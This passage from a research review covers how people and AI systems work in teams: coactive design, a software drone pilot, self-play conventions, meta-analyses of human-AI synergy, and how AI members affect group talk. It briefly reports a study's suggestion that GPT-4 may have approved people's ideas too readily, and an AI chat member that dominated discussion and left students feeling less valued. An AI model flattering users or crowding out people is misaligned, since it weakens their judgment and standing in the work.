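To find these dependencies, a designer draws up an interdependence table, which lists the steps of a task, how well one member can perform each step alone, and how the others could help. The table below covers a task the drone crew might face, reaching a target at the far end of a mountain valley. The software navigator is the main performer, and the pilot supports it.

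| Step | Navigator alone | What the pilot can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot a route from the map | Can do it, but unreliably | Checks that catch some bad routes (soft) | The pilot sees the route drawn over the terrain and can change it |
| Find out whether cloud fills the valley | Cannot do it | A look at the forward camera (hard) | The navigator always asks before the aircraft enters, and the pilot's answer changes the route |
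| Send the next waypoint | Can do it reliably | Notice of when the pilot will be ready (soft) | The navigator can receive this notice, and the pilot knows when to expect the waypoint |

The requirements in the last column follow from the dependencies. The cloud step needs all three, because the pilot must see the valley, know that the question will come in time, and be able to affect the route by answering. Without the table, an engineer might have built a better route planner but given the pilot no way to report the cloud.

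The designer then fills in the table again with the roles reversed, so that the pilot plots the route and the navigator checks the fuel. Supporting both arrangements gives the crew a fallback. Each remedy can also create a new dependency. For example, a blind person with a guide dog no longer needs to see obstacles but does need a way to tell the dog where to go.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't directly address the time and effort that coordination takes. The table shows where a pilot could check the route, but the designer still has to decide whether the check is worth the pilot's time. A check is more useful over mountains, where the software is less reliable, than over flat country.

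Johnson's team used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Operators guided a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed mud, got into a vehicle and attached a hose to a tap. DARPA limited the flow of data between operator and robot to encourage autonomy, but the team accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved.

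The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This failed many times because the robot couldn't tell whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it. In the contest's five hose runs, 8 of the 50 sequences still failed, but the operator and robot recovered every time.

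The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, but this is only weak evidence for the method, since the 26 qualifying teams also differed in their skill and software. The hose episode is more informative because one team tried the same job both ways, although Johnson and colleagues don't give a count of the first version's failures.

### The synthetic pilot

In experiments with drone crews in the 2010s, a software pilot did its own job but coordinated badly with the human navigator and photographer. For each target, the navigator had to provide information, then the pilot and photographer had to negotiate, and finally the photographer had to give feedback.

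Researchers measured this sequence with a coordination score, which is the time from information to feedback divided by the time from negotiation to feedback. If the waypoint details arrive at minute 0, the pilot and photographer settle the altitude at minute 2, and the photographer reports at minute 3, the score is 3 ÷ 1, or 3. If they settle the altitude at minute 0 and the details arrive at minute 1, with the report still at minute 3, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated too early, before the details arrived. Researchers can follow the score from target to target to see whether a crew has a steady routine.

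*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the main experiment, which had 70 participants in 30 crews. The pilot was the software in ten crews, a human novice in ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The software was a model of human thinking with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still had trouble with the variety of ordinary messages, so the researchers gave its crewmates a template for writing to it. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions. The first three measures in the table have a maximum of 1,000.

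| Average | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Experienced human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates between members | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports that crews with the software pilot did as well on whole missions as crews of novices but dealt with targets less efficiently. The difference in mission score between these groups was not statistically significant. The software stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers estimated the missing scores. Crews with the software got worse over the five missions, while those with the experienced pilot improved.

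The National Academies committee attributes the delays to the software's failure to anticipate what its teammates would need to know. It could exchange messages in restricted language, but its teammates had to ask for the information they needed, and the crew lost time at each target. The teammates also adapted to how the software behaved, until coordination broke down across the whole crew.

Cooke and colleagues describe the crews with the software as "pulling" information from one another more than "pushing" it to whoever needed it, but their counts support only part of this. These crews did volunteer fewer updates and repeat more requests, but they asked about each other's status less often than the novice crews did, about 5.5 times against 14.2 in the first mission. The novices' questions fell to 7.4 by the last mission as they learned what to volunteer. The number in the software crews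 hardly changed, and this failure to learn to coordinate is the clearest sign of trouble.

One member's habits can spread to the others, an effect called entrainment. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) reports that crews with the passive software pilot settled into very rigid communication patterns. All-human novice crews had the least stable patterns, while crews with the experienced pilot fell in between and performed best. Entrainment can therefore also help a crew. The experienced pilot's crewmates were ordinary participants, but they shared more information when someone prompted them at the right time. The National Academies committee suggests that an AI system could coach a team in the same way, and cites a study in which coordination coaching improved teamwork in mock resuscitations.

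Perhaps the crews worked badly with the software because they knew it was software. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, all 20 crews had a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. Average scores were almost identical, at 256 for the crews told this and 259 for the others. However, the deception may not have worked. Of the navigators and photographers who were told the pilot was synthetic, 90% later said they had suspected a person, though the question was leading. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues found that when conditions deteriorated, pairs of people volunteered more information to each other, while pairs of a person and a supposed AI volunteered less.

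The software pilot is now an old system. A current language model would need no template and would understand nearly anything its crewmates typed. But understanding requests is different from anticipating what teammates will need, and a model that waited to be asked would cause the same delays.

### Private conventions

People often rely on convention to anticipate each other's actions. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues list convention as one of the ways people coordinate, along with explicit agreement, precedent (how the parties handled the same thing last time) and salience (one option stands out). Programs can also develop conventions, but machine-learning researchers found that these often work only among the programs that developed them.

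The cause is *self-play*, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. Suppose two players meet in a corridor and each must step to their own left or right. Each scores 1 if both choose the same direction and 0 otherwise. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on either left or right. If half of all agents settle on left and half on right, each scores 1 with its own copy but averages only 0.5 with an agent drawn at random, because it matches half of them.

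If the agents are then paired with people, 90% of whom step right, an agent trained to step right will average 0.9 and one trained to step left will average 0.1. Both had perfect scores in training, so a developer could not tell from those scores that one of them would be nearly useless to people.

An agent that can learn during the encounter does much better. Suppose the left-stepping agent meets the same person ten times and always copies the person's previous move. If the person never changes sides, the agent misses at most once and averages 0.91 per round. But if the person also copies the agent, a pair that starts on different sides will swap sides every round and never match. This illustrates the warning about adaptation from Klein, Woods and colleagues.

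Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the problem with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of *Overcooked* in which two cooks make and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by self-play had learned to work with partners that played as they did, and they did much worse with people than with their own copies. The researchers then recorded people playing, trained a program to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that program as its partner. The new agent generally did better with real people because it had learned how people tend to play, just as an agent in the corridor does better if it learns that most people step right.

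Developers often have no recordings of people to learn from. They then face *zero-shot coordination*, in which an agent must work well from the first move with a partner it has never met. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents pick one of the nine, but two strangers who do this will match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both notice that nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, they will pull the tenth and score 0.9.

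Other-play trains agents to take this into account by randomly relabelling interchangeable things, so that an arbitrary choice no longer works. The method relies on one option standing out, so it can't help in the corridor, where neither side does. An agent there has to learn what people usually do.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints and the maximum score is 25. A self-play agent might learn that a hint about red cards means "discard your oldest card", which no stranger could guess. The self-play agents scored about 24 with themselves but only about 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. With other-play and an extra training task about the agents' own hidden cards, the score between separately trained agents rose to about 22.

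Later researchers varied the partners or kitchens that agents trained with. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an *Overcooked* agent with many different partners, including half-trained ones that played clumsily, and people preferred it to the alternatives. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues trained an agent with a single partner but across an enormous number of kitchen layouts, and it worked better with people than rival agents did. An agent that rarely sees the same kitchen twice can't rely on a private routine for it, and seems to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of the way.

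Language models have an advantage over all of these agents because they learn many human conventions from human writing and can ask about others. Further training among copies of the same model might still give them habits that puzzle people, so a good score in a team of copies remains weak evidence of how well an agent will work with a person.

### Considerate partners

People may not want to work with an agent even when they score well with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with a learned other-play agent and with a program that followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program. In Attig and colleagues' 2026 study, Hanabi players also felt much more like a team with the rule-based Piers than with Rainbow, a learned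 agent. But Rainbow was also a poor partner, which may have contributed to the difference.

In *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences* (2025), Lukas Mayer and colleagues studied which AI partners people prefer. They built five agents that differed in how, and how much, they adapted to their human partner's actions. Participants worked with some of the agents, rated their traits and chose a favourite. Participants preferred agents that were more considerate of human actions to agents that simply maximised performance.

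The researchers found evidence that people dislike an unequal division of the work and want a partner that leaves them something worthwhile to do. A player whose partner always gets to the target first may share a high score without contributing much. In this study, making the agents considerate made people like them more without reducing performance, so a developer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to prefer them.

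## Do human-AI teams outperform people or AI working alone?

The considerate agents in Mayer and colleagues' study made people happier with their partner without changing the score. An employer deciding whether people and AI should do a job together will usually care about the score first, and whether it looks good depends on what it is compared with. A team shows *augmentation* if it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* if it does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone.

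If the law requires doctors to read every scan, a hospital only needs to know whether an AI assistant augments them. A hospital should also ask about synergy if it could let the AI read scans alone, because without synergy the doctors add nothing to accuracy and may reduce it.

### A hundred choices

Suppose a person and an AI system each make the same 100 two-way choices, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. The AI is right on 80 and the person on 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong.

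| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

They disagree on 38 choices, and one of them is right each time. A team that always sided with whichever was right would score 94. A team that settled disagreements by coin toss would get half of the 38 right and score 75, five more than the person alone and five fewer than the AI alone. This second team shows augmentation without synergy, and its result would look like a success in a study that didn't test the AI alone.

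The team can beat the AI only if the person overrules it selectively. If the person overrules it on 10 of the 14 choices where only the person is right, and on 8 of the 24 where only the AI is right, the team gets 82 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. If the person overrules it on 12 of those 24 instead of 8, the team gets 78.

The ceiling of 94 assumes that the person and the AI make errors independently. If the person also makes every error the AI makes, at least one of them is right on only 80 choices, so no method of choosing between their answers can beat the AI. If they never make the same error, one of them is always right and the ceiling is 100. The overlap doesn't affect the coin-tossing team, which scores 75 in all three cases.

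*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that human and AI errors must meet for a team to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompting them to make different errors from people helped little. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests why human and AI errors might overlap in research, where both may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions.

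### What the averages show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.64 means a difference of 6.4 points.

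On average across the experiments, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did not achieve synergy, which would require outperforming both people alone and AI alone. They fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

Results differed by type of task. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, the combinations did better by 0.19. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, probably because it rests on only 34 effect sizes.

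Which party was stronger mattered even more. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, which counts as both augmentation and synergy. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 but beat the person alone by 0.74. On average, then, people gained from working with AI in both groups, including when they were weaker than the AI.

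One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, and in two of them the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right about 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If the errors were independent, at least one party would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both tasks left room for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, so people who judge reviews only slightly better than chance would have little basis for overruling it.

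Comparing a team with the better of the person or the AI working alone is also a demanding test, because an organisation can choose the better one only if it has tested both. An organisation that hasn't might sensibly combine them to avoid relying entirely on the worse one.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments predate the strongest language models and mostly tested classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. There was also some reason to hope the loss was temporary. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about how people oversee AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

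Research on generative AI shows the same loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for these newer systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Difference from people alone (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Difference from the better party alone (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
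| Effect sizes behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. The larger loss in 2026 is much weaker evidence that collaboration is getting worse, because it comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The gain over people alone may be overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

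Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis come with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest, more than 90%, don't show whether the person made the AI's work better or worse. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are much weaker than those of late 2026.

Where researchers tested the AI alone, it did much better than people on decision tasks and about as well as them on creation tasks. Some of the difference between task types in the 2024 analysis may therefore be due to how well the AI performed relative to people.

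Combinations also did better, by both measures, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is promising because people who do different parts of a job from the AI don't have to judge every answer it gives. But only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these may differ from the others in further ways.

### Two experiments in commercial work

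Most of these experiments used tasks that researchers had designed for them. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) instead gave 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble real problems from their own business units. Between May and July 2024, participants each worked for a day, either alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI then rated the 550 resulting proposals.

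The table shows how far each group's average quality exceeded that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 (baseline) | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it, so AI helped them about as much as a colleague would have. The evidence that AI helped pairs is much weaker, since their gain from 0.24 to 0.39 was not statistically significant. Adding a colleague when someone already had AI raised the average by only 0.02.

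A second person may still help to produce exceptional work. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of those from individuals without AI. But the difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so companies can't yet be confident that adding a second person helps.

AI helped people come up with better ideas, but apparently not choose between them. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. Those with AI still developed better ideas on average because their initial five were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have approved people's ideas too readily, or that people find it harder to judge ideas they did not fully work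 out themselves.

This experiment shows augmentation, but it had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone. In many of the proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from GPT-4, so it might have done nearly as well by itself. But it might also have done badly without people who knew the business.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI a more active role. They had 2,234 participants make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, each working with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, rewrite the text, choose pictures and generate new ones. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

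Participants with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker in 40 minutes than participants with a human partner. Human pairs still made more in total because they had two workers. By the paper's figures, a pair of people made about 7.6 advertisements and a person with an AI partner made roughly 5.8. The AI therefore replaced much, but not all, of a human partner's output.

On a seven-point scale, the advertisements made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for pictures. They also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report.

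This experiment shows what happens when an AI partner replaces a human one. It can't show augmentation or synergy, because neither people nor the agent worked alone. People with an AI partner gave more instructions and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves than people with a human partner. In human-AI pairs, people who kept their messages to the task made better advertisements, while human pairs that had more friendly conversation produced more. These last two findings are correlations, and people who are good at advertising may also be better at giving instructions.

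### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI can be accurate and still add little to what a person already knows. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when the person doesn't realise this. In the model, the person and the AI each have a set of *cues*, or pieces of evidence. A radiologist's cues might include a faint line on the scan and where the patient feels pain. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Someone who shows *correlation neglect* treats all of the AI's evidence as new, and so counts the shared cues twice.

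Suppose that a radiologist has ten cues and that every cue is equally informative. The radiologist trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap. The fourth column of the table gives the number of separate cues, each counted once, that would produce the team's accuracy.

| AI's cues | Of these, shared | Different cues in all | Team is as accurate as | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 9.8 cues | Radiologist alone (10) |
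| 10 | 8 | 12 | 11.1 cues | Team |
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 11.5 cues | AI alone (12) |

With the weakest AI, the radiologist counts four shared cues twice, which leaves too little weight for the six that only the radiologist has. The AI's one new cue doesn't make up for this, so the radiologist would do better alone. With the strongest AI, the radiologist has no cues that the AI lacks and can only distort its answer. A radiologist who counted every cue once would do at least as well with the AI as either would alone.

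Trusting the AI less can help a person who counts evidence twice. If the radiologist gives the AI's cues half weight, the team with the weakest AI improves from 9.8 to 10.2, just above the radiologist alone. But the team with the strongest AI falls from 11.5 to 11.1. How much trust produces the most accurate decisions depends on the AI and on how much its cues overlap with the radiologist's.

In this model, double counting changes the decision only when the radiologist and the AI disagree. If both sets of cues point to a fracture, so does their sum. But when the radiologist's own cues rightly outweigh the shared ones, counting the shared cues again because the AI repeats them can reverse the decision. Agreement does harm in another way, by making the radiologist more confident and so less likely to look for further evidence. In WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*,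 a press release from MIT, for example, a radiologist takes the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right.

In the model, double counting makes the team do worse than the person alone only when the AI is the weaker party, and even then the team does better than the AI. The model therefore does not support the press release's further claim that a team with a lot of overlap and double counting will do worse than either party alone.

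Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first, then saw an AI's response and could change their answer. They were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with AI. People with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Those with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's 78.7% alone.

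Double counting probably contributed little to the loss to GPT-4o. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, even someone who ignored overlap completely would do worse with the AI than alone only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The main problem was that people rejected too many of GPT-4o's correct answers. They followed it on 70% of disagreements, while a simulated rule that followed it on 92% scored 87.7%. This experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing the prediction that repeated evidence does harm.

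With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real people. The rule used only the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question, while people could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for the same two models. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People also did better with the AI than without it on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't simply have been copying its answers. Kong and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI recommended a definite answer, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a person probably has more to contribute when the AI doesn't give one.

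### Learning when to overrule

People could overrule an AI more selectively if they found out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and finds that most gave participants little chance to find this out. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants were told what the right answer had been.

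Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations, people using AI fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.31 when they got no feedback, and beat it by 0.30 when they did. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern makes sense if explanations are useful mainly to people who have learned which ones tend to accompany correct answers. It may also help explain why the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations.

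The evidence is still thin. The gain of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it is compatible with a small loss. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so studies with feedback may have done better for some other reason. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the work, adds that nobody yet knows how well the findings apply to language models.

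Learning can also fail to produce synergy. In case-by-case data from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following a better AI can raise the team to the AI's level, but the team can exceed that level only if the person learns where the AI fails. In the example of 100 choices, a person who always follows the AI scores 80 and gets none of the other 14.

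Many jobs give people worse feedback than a laboratory could. A radiologist who misses a fracture may hear about it weeks later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital. Employers who want people to learn when to overrule an AI may have to collect the outcomes and show them to the people who made the decisions.

### When the AI does better alone

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed training AI systems to maximise *team utility*, which covers both the quality of the final decision and the effort the person spends checking the AI's answers. By this measure, a slightly less accurate AI could be better than the most accurate one if its mistakes are easier to anticipate, because the person then knows which answers to check.

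The team that got 82 of the 100 choices right beat the AI alone, which got 80, but it also used the person's time. If a right answer earns 1 point and checking each choice takes 0.05 points' worth of that time, the team's utility is 82 − 5, or 77, so the AI alone is the better option despite the team's synergy. If each wrong answer also loses 5 points, as a missed fracture might, the team scores −13 and the AI alone −20, so the checking is worthwhile.

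If the AI is more accurate alone, the team still scores worse, even when checking the AI's work takes little effort. The case for involving people then has to rest on something the score doesn't measure.

One such consideration is accountability. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation can be the right measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. At the rates Kong and colleagues found for GPT-4o, leaving the final answer to a person would add about 33 errors per 1,000 questions. That may be acceptable if it means someone can answer for a prison sentence, but it would be hard to justify for sorting photographs. Accountability also doesn't always require a person to decide each case, because someone can answer for a system by testing it, setting its limits and auditing a sample of its decisions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns against keeping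 a person in the process merely as a formality, and a doctor's signature would be little more than that at 300 readings an hour.

The evidence is weak for another common argument, that people may be needed for rare cases unlike anything the AI met in training. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did not beat the AI alone on unfamiliar cases in three difficult tasks. AI can also have the advantage in rare cases. The MIT press release points out that an AI assistant may have information about patients with rare characteristics whom a radiologist has never encountered.

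The argument is stronger if it rests on what the person knows rather than on how unusual the case is. A doctor who has examined the patient may know that the pain is in the other wrist, which even a perfect reading of the scan would not reveal. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person with a cue that the AI lacks, such as this one, can in principle improve on even a much stronger AI. That advantage ends once someone gives the AI the same information.

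People who stop practising may lose the skill to check the AI or take over from it, which is a reason to keep them doing the work even when that makes the results somewhat less accurate now. The experiments in these meta-analyses provide little evidence about such losses because they mostly measure performance on the task at hand. But people don't always need to practise on real patients. Pilots keep up many of their emergency skills in simulators, and radiologists could read old scans whose outcomes are known.

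Finally, somebody has to choose the goal. In the experiments, researchers decided what counted as success before anyone started work, but outside experiments that decision is often the hard part. Ju and Aral's advertisements had better text but worse pictures and less variety, and the think tank would have to decide how much it cared about each. An AI system can advise on that choice, perhaps very well, but greater accuracy doesn't entitle it to decide what the think tank should want.

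This argument will hold however capable AI becomes, but it supports human direction more than teamwork. The people at Anthropic chose the theorem for their 1,000 agents and then left them to prove it. Working alongside the AI makes more sense when people discover what they want only as the work progresses. For example, a client may see the first draft of an advertisement and realise that it is aimed at the wrong readers.

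## How does an AI teammate change relations among the people around it?

The experiments on performance measure what a team produces, and many of them put only one person in each team. When several people work with an AI system, they also answer each other's questions, decide how frank to be with one another and notice who needs help. An AI teammate can change all of this even if the work turns out just as well.

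### Talk between people

Nia Nixon and colleagues looked for such changes in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), an experiment with 80 undergraduates in 33 teams. Seventeen teams had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI member called Clever Lamarr, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss, by text chat, a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The researchers then compared the content of each message with what the same person and the other team members had written before.

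Clever Lamarr wrote more than anyone else and stayed closest to its own earlier messages, but it added the least new information. What the students in its teams wrote had less to do with what other people had just written. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat, and these effects appeared almost at once.

Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, accepts these results but thinks the original paper's title claims too much. The results come from one talkative AI persona in a single short session between strangers. The study also didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it can't show that the AI's dominance made students feel less valued. Another problem is that the teams with an AI member had two people and the others had three.

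That last difference matters because an AI member takes up some of the conversation however people feel about it. Suppose it writes half of the messages and each of the two students writes a quarter. Two-thirds of the messages a student could answer then come from the AI, so a student who replies without regard to who wrote a message will reply to the other student only a third of the time. In an all-student team, every reply goes to a student. If the AI wrote 30% of the messages and the students split the rest equally, the other student would get 54% of the replies. Adding teams of two students without an AI, and teams of three students with one, would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer people.

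AI members tend to communicate more than their human teammates. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), from the same research group, found that teams with and without an AI member did not differ significantly in how many turns people took, but word counts were more uneven in teams with an AI member. It cites earlier work in which AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as human ones. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that, in a very different kind of task, the AI member communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates, and the team as a whole communicated less than all-human teams did.

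Some people may prefer to address the AI rather than each other. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people discussed ethical problems in groups with several AI participants, and often put their questions and criticisms to the AI. They considered the human contributions more valuable, but worried that asking a person a follow-up question would seem confrontational and harm relations in the group. Talking less to each other can therefore help people avoid conflict, but they also learn less about what the others think.

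An AI member can also make people more likely to get a reply. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with online discussion threads. In human-only threads, 63% of the people who posted got no reply, compared with 27% or 21% in threads with AI participants, depending on the type of AI. People replied to each other less when the AI participants were generic (0.35 replies per person, against 0.48 in human-only threads), but not when the AI participants had distinct personas (0.50). So an AI member does not always displace talk between people, and its design seems to matter.

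### Encouraging and contrarian teammates

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's manner in an experiment with 905 people recruited online. Each person joined a group of three in which one or both of the others could be AI, but the researchers only mentioned this possibility afterwards. Each group had ten minutes to discuss one of three tasks by text: ranking salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash in extreme cold, debating whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Everyone also did the task alone before and after the discussion.

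Some AI members were *supportive*, praising people's ideas and looking for agreement. Others were *contrarian*, questioning assumptions and raising objections. Both kinds wrote about 12 messages in ten minutes. People identified AI members as AI 31% of the time and mistook human members for AI 28% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

The researchers asked participants about psychological safety, the belief that group members can take risks, such as admitting a mistake, without others holding it against them. Raters who didn't know which groups included AI scored the discussions. The table gives the differences from all-human groups in standard deviations.

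| | Two people, one supportive AI | Two people, one contrarian AI | One person, two contrarian AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| Quality of discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 | Not significant |
| Individual improvement on the survival task | Not significant | +0.85 | Not significant |

These are large effects for ten minutes of chat. A difference of −0.67 means the average person with one contrarian AI felt less safe than about three-quarters of the people in all-human groups. Satisfaction with the team did not differ significantly. The groups in the first two columns had the same number of people, so group size can't explain the difference between them. That difference suggests that an AI member's manner matters a great deal.

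The experiment had no groups in which a person played the contrarian, so it can't show whether people react worse to a contrarian AI than to an equally contrarian human. Yan and colleagues also excluded 67 people who had written very little. If a contrarian AI discouraged some of them from writing, the results understate the harm.

The last row of the table shows that people who had argued with a contrarian AI improved more on the survival task than those in all-human groups, though they felt less safe. Contradiction may not be necessary for this gain, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62. But a firm that looked only at scores on this task might well choose the contrarian AI.

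### Leaving the work to the AI

People may also do less work because they expect an AI member to do it, which psychologists call free riding or social loafing. *Towards Human-AI-Collaboration in Brainstorming* (Memmert and Tavanapour, 2023) reports a study in which 24 people brainstormed with GPT-3, a language model far weaker than those of 2026. The model's ideas stimulated people, but the study also found "a risk of free riding". Richter and Schwabe cite it for their claim that a brainstorming agent turned people into free riders. The study was mainly qualitative and concerned individuals working with the model, so it is better evidence that free riding can happen than of how much an AI member reduces effort in a group.

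Later studies of groups have not found a general decline in effort. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), people typically wrote 10 messages in all-human groups, 12 in groups with a supportive AI and 11 in groups with a contrarian one, and the differences were not significant. But they didn't know that a teammate was AI, so they had no special reason to leave the work to it. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) labeled one teammate as AI in a game where players decide how much to contribute to the group. The label made no detectable difference, perhaps because players saw only anonymous totals and responded to the group's overall behavior.

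How the software presents the AI may also affect people's effort. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared three ways of placing an AI agent in a discussion between two people. The person with stronger preferences reported less loafing in the "Roundtable" layout than in the other two, though the differences only just reached statistical significance. The more flexible person's answers did not differ between layouts.

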